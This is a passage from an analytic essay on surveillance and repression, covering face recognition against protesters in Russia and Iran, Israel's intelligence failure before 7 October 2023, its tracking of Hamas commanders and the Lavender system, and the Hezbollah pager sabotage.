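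After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police also used the cameras to detain people before they could protest. The metro system flagged known activists as they passed through a station, and officers held them for a few hours, often without charge. Police stopped dozens of people this way on 12 June 2022, a public holiday. A Reuters investigation published in March 2023 reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that face recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters.

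Like the scanners in Afghanistan, the cameras could flag only people already on file, so preventive detention could remove known organisers but not people attending their first protest.

The European Court of Human Rights examined police use of face recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-sized cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures on Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later, and a court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a demonstration. He could not prove that police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The judges inferred it from how quickly police had found him and from the government's failure to deny it. They ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and warned that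 such methods could discourage people from protesting. Russia had left the Council of Europe by then and does not carry out the court's new rulings.

The cameras did not prevent protests against the war. OVD-Info recorded more than 19,000 detentions at anti-war protests in 2022, including about 5,000 on one Sunday in March. By the end of that month, the crowds had mostly gone. A law passed on 4 March had introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the army, and hundreds of thousands of Russians went abroad that year, including many who would likely have protested.

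### What Iran could do before the winter of 2025

Mahsa Amini, a young Kurdish woman, died in September 2022 after Iran's morality police arrested her over her clothing. The protests that followed lasted nearly six months. According to the historian Emily Blout, security forces killed more than 500 protesters and detained 22,000 people. Blout says the authorities used camera footage to identify demonstrators, but that experts still debate whether this involved face recognition.

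Security forces could also trace people through ordinary detective work. Mansur, a protester, told Forbidden Stories, a group that continues the work of threatened journalists, that a bank's camera had filmed him handing out leaflets. Security forces obtained the footage, used it to trace his 13-year-old daughter, Hasti, and went to her school to arrest her.

Iran already had face recognition software. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) describes leaked contracts under which an Iranian company secretly acquired the right to use the face recognition software FindFace in August 2019. A later licence to search recorded video cost about €80,000. Another, bought in 2021 to identify people live from 200 cameras, cost about €180,000. Company documents list the intelligence ministry and the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the regime, as users.

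Holistic Resilience's *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of “Surveillance and Interception” on Citizens* (2025) is much more sceptical. The group, which studies digital rights in Iran, found little sign of a national face recognition system and thinks that officials exaggerated what they had. In the 2025 campaign to make women wear the hijab, police identified people through number plates, SIM cards and the civil register. Every SIM card is tied to a national identity number, so police can trace a phone near a protest to a named person without face recognition.

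These accounts are mostly consistent. Two hundred live cameras would be a pilot project compared with Moscow's 200,000. But police can also run recorded footage through face recognition software months later, which observers in the street would not see. The leaks therefore show that Iran could have used face recognition in 2022, but not whether it did.

The hijab campaign also showed the limits of identifying people. The authorities said that in three months of 2023 they had sent a million warning texts, confiscated 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. Growing numbers of women still went out without the hijab, and a journalist told Blout that there were "just too many of them" to arrest.

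Other measures affected critics more. After the war with Israel in June 2025, Iran Human Rights, a group based in Norway, counted about 900 arrests. According to DW, most of those arrested had been stopped at checkpoints where officers searched their phones and allegedly found material such as footage of Israeli attacks. That summer the authorities also cut off critics' SIM cards. Radio Farda's *Speak Out, Lose Service* describes a text message telling people that "artificial intelligence" had identified their hostile activity. To get his service back, one law professor had to delete his critical posts and publish up to 20 supporting the state. The authorities may have mentioned AI to frighten people, since any official could read his posts.

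### Texts, killings and a blackout

The next protests began on 28 December 2025 among merchants in Tehran angry about inflation and the collapse of the currency. People who had been near gatherings on 29 December received a text from the Revolutionary Guards' intelligence service saying that it had noted their presence. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster in London, quoted a version telling them to keep their relatives away too. Researchers concluded that the senders had probably used phone location data, according to *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters*, which The Irish Times republished from The New York Times.

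The texts may have kept some people at home, but the protests grew for another ten days, reached every province and became the largest since the 1979 revolution. On 8 January the authorities cut off the internet and telephones. That night and the next, security forces killed protesters on a scale Iran had not seen in decades.

The British Home Office's *Iran* (2026), a bulletin for officials who decide asylum claims, compiles daily protest counts from two American research groups. The groups recorded 60 protests on 10 January, 22 on the 11th, 14 on the 12th and seven on the 13th, then only one from the 14th to the 28th. The blackout must have hidden some protests, and people in Tehran still chanted from their windows, but other accounts also describe quiet streets full of armed patrols.

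The blackout was unusually complete. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Irans 2026 Shutdown* (2026) reports that even the domestic internet, mobile phones and landlines went down. This stopped protesters from coordinating and slowed news of the killings. If the mobile network was really off, the police probably also had no fresh location data for most phones on the nights when the crowds were largest. The government apparently considered silencing people more important than tracking them.

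### How many people were killed and arrested

Reported death tolls differ by a factor of ten. The Jerusalem Post gives the Iranian government's figure of 3,117 and a higher one that an Iranian official gave Reuters. The US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) separates the deaths it has confirmed from those it is still checking. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests* estimates arrests and contrasts its estimate with the figure in state media.

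| Source | Killed | Arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities and state media | 3,117 | 3,000 |
| Iranian official speaking to Reuters | Over 5,000, including 500 security personnel | |
| HRANA, to 28 January | 6,221 confirmed and 17,091 under investigation | 42,324 |
| Estimates collected by the Home Office, mid-January | About 12,000 to 20,000 | |
| Early estimates cited by Abdelilah and Métézeau | Over 30,000 in two days | |
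| Iran Human Rights | | At least 40,000 |

The highest death tolls are estimates made with little access to the country. HRANA's count of confirmed deaths is a minimum, because it could not check most cases during the blackout. But even the government's figure is about six times the number killed in 2022.

Iran's official count of arrests is almost certainly too low. The judiciary said it had referred 10,538 people for prosecution by 17 February, more than three times the number of arrests state media had reported. The intelligence services had also summoned at least 11,000 people by 26 January, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). HRANA later put arrests above 50,000, a figure the Associated Press could not verify, according to CBS News.

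### How the authorities traced people afterwards

As some internet access returned, the police began to detain people they believed had attended protests. Iranians and a government security official told The New York Times that interrogators used face recognition and phone data to question detainees for hours. The official said the aim was to find the "leaders of the riots". Mahdi Saremifar, a researcher at Holistic Resilience, said the government ends up with a long list of names and can visit each person a month or two later.

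This is the strongest evidence that Iran used face recognition on protesters, but it comes from people who could see only part of the process. A detainee shown a photograph cannot tell whether software or an informer identified the person in it. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian security researcher who examined the FindFace documents, assumes that the system was running in January. Abdelilah and Métézeau say that nobody can verify this on the ground.

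Much of the search for protesters relied on older methods. Human Rights Watch found evidence that security forces used video from street cameras and drones, but it also describes home raids, beatings and checkpoints where armed men searched phones. A phone taken at a checkpoint could contain videos of the protest and the names of friends who had been there. Moheimany and Akbari (2026) report in *Tehran mosques used to surveil, shoot at January protesters* that security forces watched crowds from mosques across the city. Doctors told Reuters that injured protesters were sometimes taken straight from hospital into detention, according to Ynetnews' *Iran launches mass arrests to prevent protest revival*. Milad Ebrahimi, who had a gunshot wound, stayed away from hospital in Kurdistan for fear of arrest. The Revolutionary Guards raided his house on 1 February and took him and his brother, who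 had objected.

The authorities also accused people who had not taken part. The Irish Times reports that Iranians described being wrongly identified by both face recognition and location data. Location records are especially likely to cause such mistakes in a city. Suppose 5,000 people protest in a market district where another 45,000 live, work or shop. A list of everyone whose phone was in the area would include 50,000 people, nine in ten of whom had not protested.

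Face recognition can narrow the list of suspects, but it adds its own errors. NtechLab claims in a brochure that it can find a face among 500 million with "98% probability". If that meant the system misidentified 2% of faces, footage of 50,000 protesters would produce 1,000 false identifications. Investigators could reduce these by checking whether each identified person's phone was nearby. But where interrogators torture people into confessing, as Human Rights Watch documents in Iran, a confession may appear to confirm a misidentification.

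### The hunt from March to October 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in a bombing. Israel had reportedly prepared for the bombing partly by hacking Tehran's cameras. Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu called on Iranians to overthrow the government. Some people celebrated in the streets, but there was no uprising. The Revolutionary Guards sent another text the next morning, warning that they would treat any disruption as cooperation with the enemy.

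Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (October 2026) is the fullest account of what followed. It draws on interviews with more than 75 human rights experts, lawyers and ordinary Iranians, and describes the fiercest repression in decades. In March, investigators summoned Pouriya, a 21-year-old student who had already spent days in jail for filming protests, and accused him of helping to kill a local official. Security forces dragged 15-year-old Abbas Nio Bajizahi out of bed, and he next appeared blindfolded in a video confession.

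In January, according to reports collected by the Home Office, courts had sentenced more than 800 protesters to death, and Iran halted the executions after American threats. Executions began in March, after the war had started, and Iran Human Rights has counted at least 34 over the January protests since then (International Business Times, *Iran Has Executed Dozens Of January Protesters*, 2026). One trial in Isfahan ended with ten death sentences, and Ghazi's *New Details Emerge On Trial Of Protesters* describes allegations of torture and rape threats in the case. Amnesty International counted more than 6,000 arbitrary arrests after the war began, though these included journalists, lawyers and members of minorities as well as protesters.

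Iran has also pursued critics and protesters abroad, according to Reuters findings summarised in *Como o Irã persegue manifestantes no exterior* (Galão, 2026). Zahra, a student in Istanbul, had criticised the government on Instagram. In late February, intelligence officers told her father that they would arrest her mother unless Zahra deleted her posts within eight hours. She deleted them, but the officers then threatened to seize the family's property. Iman Asghari, an engineer with a ten-year sentence for protests in 2018, is fighting deportation from Georgia. His family says that the Iranian embassy refused him the passport he needs to go elsewhere.

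Neither case required advanced technology. Zahra posted in a way that let officials find her family, so they only had to read her account and visit the family's home.

Many Iranians told Reuters that fear was keeping people off the streets. The dangers included gunfire, execution, arrest and harm to their relatives, and the interviews do not separate fear of these from fear of being identified.

### Studies of surveillance and unrest

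Two studies have tried to isolate the effect of surveillance in other countries. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared about 9,000 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. They found that local police bought more face recognition software after unrest in their area. Simply comparing unrest in areas with more and less of the software would therefore be misleading, because the areas with the most software would also be those with the most unrest.

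They therefore used the weather, as some studies of drone strikes had, because rain and heat affect protests but are beyond the control of local police. The economists found that good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought a lot of face recognition. For example, if good weather normally brought ten extra protests but only six where police had the software, the missing four would be a sign of the software's effect.

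The result suggests that face recognition helps prevent protests, but the economists acknowledge they could not estimate its effect directly. Police who buy the software may also hire informers or patrol more. The data on unrest came from news reports, so heavier censorship in the same places would look like fewer protests. The study also counted incidents, so it cannot show how many people stayed away from each one. Most of the incidents were local disputes rather than part of a national movement that could threaten the government.

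Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski found nearly the opposite in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (2022), a study of secret police in communist Poland. Communities with more secret police had more protests but less sabotage. To check that this was not because police were sent where trouble was expected, they used the postings of Catholic priests who secretly worked as informers. They argue that these postings had little to do with local unrest. They think being watched angered people and gave them a reason to show openly where they stood.

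Both results may be right. Informers can stop sabotage because it needs secrecy, while a protest gains from being seen. Chinese police were also buying the ability to name everyone in a crowd of thousands, which Polish informers could not do. Neither study covers a country where the state had just shot thousands of demonstrators.

### Why the protests did not resume

| | Hong Kong | Russia | Iran |
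|---|---|---|---|
| Main protests | June 2019 to early 2020 | Early 2021; February to March 2022 | December 2025 to January 2026 |
| Killed by security forces | None by gunfire | None known | Thousands |
| Arrests | 10,279 | Over 11,000 in early 2021; over 19,000 in 2022 | 3,000 to over 50,000, depending on the source |
| What came shortly before the decline | Pandemic restrictions, then the security law | Mass arrests and long prison terms | Mass killing and a blackout |

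In all three places, large protests began even though people knew that the state might identify them. Moscow's face recognition system had been running for two years when Russians protested against the war in Ukraine. Iran expanded its surveillance for three years after 2022, and then faced bigger crowds than before.

The timing in Iran suggests that lethal force was the main reason the January protests stopped. Recorded protests fell by almost 90% between 10 and 13 January, before the police could have worked through much of their footage. The location texts had gone out earlier, while the protests were still growing.

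Surveillance probably mattered more in the following months. Arrests at home weeks after a massacre end any hope that the state will stop at clearing the streets, and they give anyone who took part a reason to keep quiet. In Russia, where police did not shoot protesters, identification probably made a larger difference, because it added a lasting risk of arrest to the small risk on the day. Suppose police detain 1% of a crowd on the spot and later identify and arrest another 4% from footage. A protester's risk rises from 1% to 5%. Someone who attends ten such protests would have about a 40% chance of arrest instead of about 10%.

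That calculation depends on police having time to pursue everyone they identify. Moscow's police could pursue the crowds of 2021, but Iran's could not punish every woman who went without a hijab. A government can compensate by punishing a few people very severely, as Iran has done with its executions.

The quiet since January is also too short to show that any of these measures has had a lasting effect. Iran's previous national waves of protest began in about January 2018, November 2019 and September 2022, and the next wave began 22, 34 and 39 months later, respectively. Nine or ten calm months would have been normal after any of them.

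Some opposition has already returned in another form. On 16 September 2026, the fourth anniversary of Amini's death, shopkeepers in several western cities closed their businesses while security forces patrolled outside, according to Iran International's *Security forces deploy as shops in western Iran strike* (2026). The strikers gave up their anonymity, since police could identify them by their closed shops. They may have expected a lighter punishment for closing a shop than for marching.

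## Hamas under Israeli surveillance, before and after 7 October 2023

Iran's police controlled the streets, so they could arrest the protesters they identified. Israel had no police in the Gaza Strip, which the Islamist movement Hamas had governed since 2007, so it watched mostly from outside. The strip, which is about 40 km long and has more than two million inhabitants, was probably one of the most closely observed places in the world. Hamas still sent thousands of fighters across the border by surprise on 7 October 2023. Israel has hunted the group's commanders since then.

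### What Israel could see in Gaza

Unit 8200, the signals intelligence arm of the Israeli army, intercepted calls and messages. Drones flew overhead, and young conscripts known as spotters watched feeds from cameras along the border. In 2021 Israel finished a barrier that cost about a billion dollars and added sensors and an underground wall. The security agency Shin Bet was responsible for informants.

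Israeli surveillance of Hamas had large gaps. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that Unit 8200 concentrated on senior leaders and had a deliberate policy of not tracking lower-ranking commanders or fighters. According to The New York Times, the unit also stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios a year before the attack because officers thought it was a waste of effort.

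Hamas also hid a great deal in tunnels. After an 11-day war in May 2021, the Israeli army believed it had destroyed 100 km of them, but it later learned that it had destroyed only 25 km of a network of about 500 km, according to The Jerusalem Post.

In 2012 the Israeli government ended the work in Gaza of Unit 504, which ran agents for the army, and left the recruitment of informants there to Shin Bet. Some of The Jerusalem Post's sources say Hamas had caught most of Shin Bet's informants by 2023. Others say Shin Bet still had many and cannot explain why none of them warned of the 7 October attack.

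### The Jericho Wall plan

Hamas began discussing a large attack after its 2014 war with Israel, and Yahya Sinwar developed the plan after becoming the group's leader in Gaza in 2017, according to *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025). Israeli military intelligence obtained a copy of the plan in March 2022 and called it Jericho Wall. The New York Times later reported that the document was about 40 pages long. Under the plan, rockets would provide cover while drones knocked out the cameras and automatic guns on the border. Gunmen would then cross by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot to overrun army bases.

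Intelligence officers thought the plan was beyond Hamas's abilities. They did not connect it with earlier versions, which might have shown them that Hamas had been working on it for years. Herzi Halevi, who became the army's chief of staff in January 2023, first heard of the plan two weeks into the war, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*.

A sergeant in Unit 8200, known publicly as V., took the plan seriously. She had followed Hamas exercises and heard fighters talk about killing everyone in certain Israeli villages. Shortly before the attack, she wrote in an email that this was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel responded to her warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me". *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study of the intelligence failure, opens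 with both quotations.

The Jerusalem Post says the lieutenant colonel either never passed V.'s warnings to the head of military intelligence or did so vaguely on 3 October. It also gives some reasons for his doubts: V. never predicted a date, her unit's main job was to collect information rather than analyse it, and she had been warning of an invasion since 2022 but none had happened.

V.'s record was better than it looked. Hamas had come close to invading in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023, but the army learned this only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners. Military intelligence had warned of danger in April 2023, but when Hamas called off the attack at the last moment, officers treated the warning as a false alarm.

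Spotters on the border had noticed the preparations too. Months before the attack, one of them, Noa Melman, wrote three reports about unusual training near the barrier, according to *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025). Higher-ranking officers thought Hamas was only keeping up its fighters' skills and morale.

### The night before the attack

The first warning signs came at about 9 p.m. on 6 October. Dozens of Israeli SIM cards became active in Gaza, fighters entered tunnels, and Hamas seemed to be preparing rockets. Ynetnews counts five signs in all. Intelligence officers found an innocent explanation for each, usually that the same thing had happened before without an attack. They also thought Hamas might be nervous because of leaked reports that Israel was considering assassinating its leaders.

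Officers shared only fragments of what they knew, partly because they feared that a visible alert would show Hamas how Israel was watching it. No one put all the signs together, and no one briefed the head of the air force. Halevi and two other generals discussed the signs during the night and decided not to raise the alert level. They planned to send up more surveillance aircraft the next day.

Hamas kept the 7 October attack secret by telling most participants late. Only a few leaders knew the exact time in advance. Some senior commanders learned it a few hours before, and most fighters later still, so most of the thousands involved had to keep the secret for only one night.

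The attack began at 6.29 a.m. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that about 5,500 attackers crossed through 114 breaches in the fence and by boat and paraglider, under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones. The Gaza Division had 671 soldiers on duty for the holiday, so the attackers outnumbered them about eight to one. Around 1,200 people died, most of them civilians, and the attackers took 251 hostages.

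### Competing explanations for the failure

The army's inquiry mainly emphasizes Israeli leaders' false belief that Hamas was deterred. They thought the group had suffered badly in the May 2021 war and now wanted calm and economic growth. But the war had encouraged Hamas, because the group had won support in the region without provoking a major ground invasion. According to Krämer, the inquiry found that Israeli officials never discussed what would happen if they were wrong about Hamas.

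Israeli intelligence officers also credit Hamas with a long campaign of deception. Hamas stayed out of the fighting when a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, fought Israel in August 2022 and May 2023, although it lost prestige in Gaza by doing so. The Jerusalem Post points out, however, that Hamas had also stayed out of a conflict in 2019 and then gone to war in 2021, so its restraint may not always have been a trick. But Hamas also left misleading evidence on channels it expected Israel to monitor, and used older methods to pass on its real plans.

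Jones and Pinfold blame an overreliance on technology, which seemed to make human sources less necessary. An informant close to Sinwar might have revealed his intentions. But technology also produced some of the best warnings, since V. had worked partly from intercepted conversations and the spotters from camera images.

Hanauer and Connell put more blame on leaders, who prioritized Iran, the West Bank and the Lebanese group Hezbollah, which Israel had penetrated far more deeply than Hamas. They also argue that a rigid hierarchy stifled dissent, especially from women. Jones and Pinfold think that prejudice against young female conscripts may have played a part, but warn against overstating this. They have seen no evidence that anyone told Israel's political leaders about Jericho Wall.

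In November 2025 an expert committee led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reported on the quality of the army's own investigations. According to Israel National News, it concluded that the army already had high-quality information that could have prompted an alert if officers had analysed it properly, so the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence. The committee also found that the army had still not adequately investigated how it handled Jericho Wall.

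That conclusion is convincing about Hamas's plan and abilities but less convincing about the date, because the army had only ambiguous signs of when the attack would come. The committee also did not examine Shin Bet or the government, so it could not determine whether better informants would have made a difference.

### What better data fusion could have fixed

Data fusion would probably have helped connect the scattered warnings. Software that compared documents might have linked Jericho Wall to its earlier versions and to the exercises V. was watching. It could also have shown all five signs to one person on the night before the attack. The army's investigators thought a single authority with all the information would probably have issued an alert.

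The conclusion would still have depended on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If the five signs were independent and each was twice as likely on the eve of an attack as on an ordinary night, together they would multiply the odds of an attack by 32.

| Chance of an attack on a given night, before the signs | Chance after all five signs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (Hamas is deterred) | 0.03% |
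| 1 in 2,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 200 | 14% |

The last row is close to what the army might have believed if it had known about the three near-invasions in the previous 18 months. An analyst who was sure that Hamas was deterred could have combined the same signs correctly and still not raised the alarm. The true gain was probably smaller than 32, because a training exercise could have produced several of the signs at once.

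Even a 1.6% chance of an attack might have justified recalling some soldiers, given what was at stake. But at that probability there would be about 60 false alarms for every real attack, and commanders tend to stop responding long before the sixtieth. Even with better fusion, an army would still have to decide how many false alarms to tolerate.

Fusion also cannot combine data that nobody collects. Thousands of Hamas fighters carried phones and radios during the attack, but according to the army's investigation, military intelligence could not provide their locations even that day. Fusion would not have overcome officers' reluctance to reveal their sources either, and it might have made Hamas's deception more effective by adding more false signs of calm.

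### How Israel found Hamas's commanders

After the attack, Israel bombed and invaded Gaza and set out to kill everyone who had planned or taken part in the assault. Al-Monitor's *Israel kills Hamas military chief in Gaza* (2026) reports that Israel has since killed five heads of Hamas's military wing, the Qassam Brigades. Israel has also killed Sinwar and many other commanders.

| Commander | Position | Death | Time survived after 7 October 2023 | How Israel found him |
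|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marwan Issa | Deputy head of the military wing | March 2024 | 5 months | Not disclosed |
| Mohammed Deif | Head of the military wing | July 2024 | 9 months | By watching a subordinate's compound |
| Yahya Sinwar | Leader of Hamas | October 2024 | 12 months | By chance |
| Mohammed Sinwar | Head of the military wing | May 2025 | 19 months | Not disclosed |
| Izz al-Din al-Haddad | Head of the military wing | May 2026 | 31 months | Not disclosed |
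| Mohammed Odeh | Head of the military wing | May 2026 | 31 months | Not disclosed |
| Nafiz Sobaih | Head of the military wing | December 2026 | 38 months | "Intelligence gathering", with no details |

Deif had led the military wing since 2002 and had survived at least seven attempts on his life. Israeli officials told The New York Times that they had been watching a compound used by Rafa Salama, the commander of Hamas's Khan Younis brigade, and struck when they learned that Deif was there. The bombs killed both men on 13 July 2024, and Gaza's health ministry said that at least 90 people died. Zarqawi, in Iraq, had also been killed after he met an associate whom his enemies were already following.

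Sinwar avoided phones and sent messages by courier from the tunnels, much as bin Laden had done from his house. In January 2024 Israeli commandos raided a tunnel complex under Khan Younis a few days after he had left it. They found documents and about a million dollars in cash.

On 16 October 2024 a patrol in Rafah exchanged fire with three men and shelled a building where one of them had taken cover. A drone filmed him sitting wounded in an armchair, but the soldiers did not know who he was. When they examined the body the next day, they noticed it looked like Sinwar. Israel confirmed his identity with dental records and other data from the 22 years he had spent in its prisons.

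Surveillance may still have contributed to Sinwar's death, since the Israeli army says constant pressure had restricted his movements. He also survived for a year partly because Israel was reportedly wary of bombing places where he might be holding hostages.

After Haddad and Odeh died within about two weeks of each other, Hamas tried to protect their successor by keeping his appointment secret. Xinhua's *Israel says it killed Hamas military chief in Gaza* (2026) cites an Israeli broadcaster's report that intelligence gathering nevertheless identified him as Sobaih. He had been in the post for about six months when a strike on a Gaza City apartment killed him and five other people on 6 December 2026, according to The Hitavada's *Israeli strike kills Hamas’ military chief in Gaza* (2026).

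Israel also killed lower-ranking commanders. In *How Israel tracked and eliminated Hamas' Rafah Brigade commander in Gaza*, Ben Kimon (2026) describes months of tracking before a drone strike on the commander's hideout. Izz al-Din Bikh, a commander in northern Gaza, survived a strike in May 2026 but died in another in September, as Halabi, Ben Kimon and Eichner (2026) report in *Hamas northern Gaza commander killed in strike after surviving assassination attempt*.

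The head of Hamas's military wing faced a much higher risk of death than an ordinary fighter. Five holders of the post died in 38 months, a risk of roughly one in eight each month. In October 2026, the head of Israeli military intelligence, Shlomi Binder, said that 4,000 of the 6,000 men who crossed the fence in the October 2023 attack were dead and 2,000 remained (Eichner and Ben Kimon, 2026, *What's behind Hamas's threat, and can it strike Israel?*). Israel said soon after the attack that it had found about 1,500 attackers' bodies on its territory. If the other 4,500 returned to Gaza, about 44% of them survived the next three years, which implies a risk of death of just over 2% a month. Most Hamas members did not take part in the attack and probably faced an even lower risk.

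### The Lavender targeting system

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said the software learned from data about known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Belonging to a messaging group with a known militant, or changing phones often, could raise a person's score.

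Early in the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army approved its use after checking a sample of several hundred and finding that about 10% were errors. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Some of the people wrongly marked had the same name as a militant, or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

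The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a target entered his family home, where he was easier to bomb. They said that in the first weeks the army permitted strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. No outsider has inspected the software or the strike records, so this dispute cannot be settled. But a Unit 8200 commander had said in a 2023 public talk that his unit used machine learning to find unknown members of a group from known ones, which makes the denial harder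 to accept in full.

The Israeli system may have been about as accurate as SKYNET, the American program that searched for couriers in Pakistan. Wrongly marking 3,700 of Gaza's 2.2 million people is a false-alarm rate of about 0.17%, close to the 0.18% in the first SKYNET results. The Israeli system's 10% error rate, the share of marked people who were marked wrongly, was far lower than SKYNET's because roughly one person in 60 in Gaza was a Hamas fighter, while couriers were far rarer in Pakistan.

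The 10% error rate may also be too low. If it was right, Lavender correctly identified about 33,000 militants, nearly as many as the 35,000 fighters Israel thought Hamas had before the war. Even allowing for several thousand members of Islamic Jihad, that list would be remarkably complete. A broad definition of "militant" could explain why so many people counted as correct matches. One officer said that the training data included civil defence workers, so the software would have learned to look for people like them.

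There is no public evidence that Lavender led Israel to any of the senior commanders. Israel already knew who most of them were but had trouble finding them.

### Hamas in late 2026

Hamas has survived as an organisation. Israel National News' *80,000 operatives* (2026) reports that, according to Israeli data from November, Hamas had about 30,000 armed members and 50,000 officials. All 17 of its government ministries and 22 of Gaza's 25 municipalities have resumed work. Hamas taxes merchants and recruits young people, though Israeli officials think it is short of cash.

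Estimates of Hamas's armed strength differ widely. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *Israel has contained Hamas*, put it at about 8,000 in June, while The Yeshiva World's *SECURITY ESTIMATE* reported an official figure of 25,000 the following month. The lower figure may count only experienced fighters. The official estimate also put the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, at 2,500 men, down from 5,000 before the war.

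Hamas remained large despite heavy losses because it recruited new fighters. Reuters reported in January 2025 that, according to American intelligence, Hamas had recruited between 10,000 and 15,000 fighters since the war began and had lost about as many. Most of the new recruits had little training.

Israeli commanders disagree about whether this counts as survival. In September 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, told ministers that Hamas was "a defeated organization" because it no longer fired back. At the same briefing, the army's head of intelligence research warned that Hamas was recruiting and rebuilding, as Ettinger and Ben Kimon (2026) report in *‘Hamas has been defeated’*. Both may be right, as Israel now holds more than 64% of the strip and its officials doubt that Hamas could repeat an attack on the scale of 2023, but they think it could still raid military posts or abduct soldiers.

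Surveillance alone also cannot explain the damage to Hamas. Israel destroyed much of Gaza, and the territory's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, has counted more than 74,800 deaths since October 2023. A ceasefire that began in October 2025 stopped the heaviest fighting, though Israel has continued to strike almost daily.

Since then Hamas has become less covert. Its members used to hide or wear civilian clothes, but Eichner and Ben Kimon report that they now appear more often in uniform and openly exercise authority. Operating openly makes members easier to find, but it lets Hamas govern. *Hamas survived Israel's military assault* (Crissy and Halabi, 2026) attributes much of the group's survival to the lack of any rival government. Yoav Gallant, then Israel's defence minister, warned the cabinet in March 2024 that it could not bring Hamas down without creating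 one.

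## Hezbollah's exploding pagers and Tehran's hacked cameras, 2024 to 2026

Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed Shia political party and armed movement in Lebanon, was larger and better armed than Hamas. It began firing on northern Israel on 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas's attack, and Israel responded by killing its commanders one after another. Hezbollah suspected that Israel was using mobile phones to find its members, so it relied more on pagers, without knowing that Israel had made them.

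### Why Hezbollah gave up phones

On 22 November 2023 a woman from southern Lebanon answered a call from a man who spoke flawless Arabic and said he was a local official. He asked whether her family was at home, and she told him they had gone to the east of the country. Minutes later a missile hit the house and killed five Hezbollah fighters. Gebeily and Bassam (2024) write that Hezbollah believed Israel had already tracked the fighters to the house and used the call to check for civilians. Their Reuters report, *Pagers and drones*, was published two months before the pager attacks.

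In December Hezbollah asked people in the south to disconnect their security cameras from the internet. By early February it had banned phones near the front and was expelling fighters who carried one. On 13 February its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told supporters to break their phones, bury them or lock them in an iron box.

Hezbollah used couriers instead, along with code words that changed almost daily, its own landline network and pagers. It suspected that Israel had penetrated the landlines too, and its technicians were splitting them into smaller networks to limit the damage from another breach. Pagers seemed safer because a pager that only receives messages sends no signal that could reveal its location (Stanford CIS, 2024). Bin Laden's satellite dish sent no signal either.

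Hezbollah had to buy its pagers from a supplier, and an enemy who controlled that supplier could reach everyone carrying one. Suppose 5,000 members carry phones, and each phone independently has a 1% chance of exposing its owner in a given year. The group would lose about 50 people a year and almost never more than 100. If the same 5,000 people carry pagers from a single supplier, and there is a 1% chance in a given year that an enemy controls it, the average loss is still 50. But the group could lose all 5,000 in one year out of 100 and would lose nobody in the other 99. The actual difference between phones and pagers was smaller, because Israel could also hack a whole phone network at once.

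### How Israel became the supplier

The Washington Post (2024) reports that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, began getting booby-trapped walkie-talkies into Lebanon in 2015. For nine years Israel used them only to listen to Hezbollah. *Nasrallah's assassination was the result of 'two decades of Israeli intelligence'*, L'Orient Today's summary of a New York Times investigation, says that a Japanese company had stopped making a popular radio in 2014 and that Unit 8200 discovered Hezbollah wanted that model for all its front-line forces. Israel made copies and eventually shipped more than 15,000.

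The pagers came later, after Mossad learned in 2022 that Hezbollah was buying them from a Taiwanese company, according to Israeli agents who spoke to the American programme 60 Minutes (Fortune, 2024). Hezbollah would have been suspicious of anything from Israel or its allies, but in 2023 a saleswoman it trusted, who was licensed to sell the Taiwanese brand, offered it a new model. Neither she nor the Taiwanese company knew about the plot, according to The Washington Post's sources. Hezbollah bought 5,000 and began handing them out in February 2024, as it was cracking down on phones.

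Israeli officials believe that Hezbollah took some of the pagers apart and found nothing. Hezbollah's mistake resembled SOE's in the Englandspiel, but the Germans caught agents a few at a time, while Israel used its access against thousands of people at once. Doing so also ended that access.

Israel timed the attack largely out of fear that Hezbollah would discover the sabotage. After the war in Gaza began, a Hezbollah technician started to suspect the walkie-talkies, and an Israeli air strike killed him. On 11 September 2024 Israel learned that Hezbollah was sending some pagers to Iran for examination. Some Israeli officials warned that setting off the devices could bring a massive missile attack, and one objected to planning an escalation "while counting on a toy". Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu approved the attack anyway. He later said that most of the walkie-talkies, which Israel had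 intended for the main blow, were still in warehouses.

### The attacks of 17 and 18 September 2024

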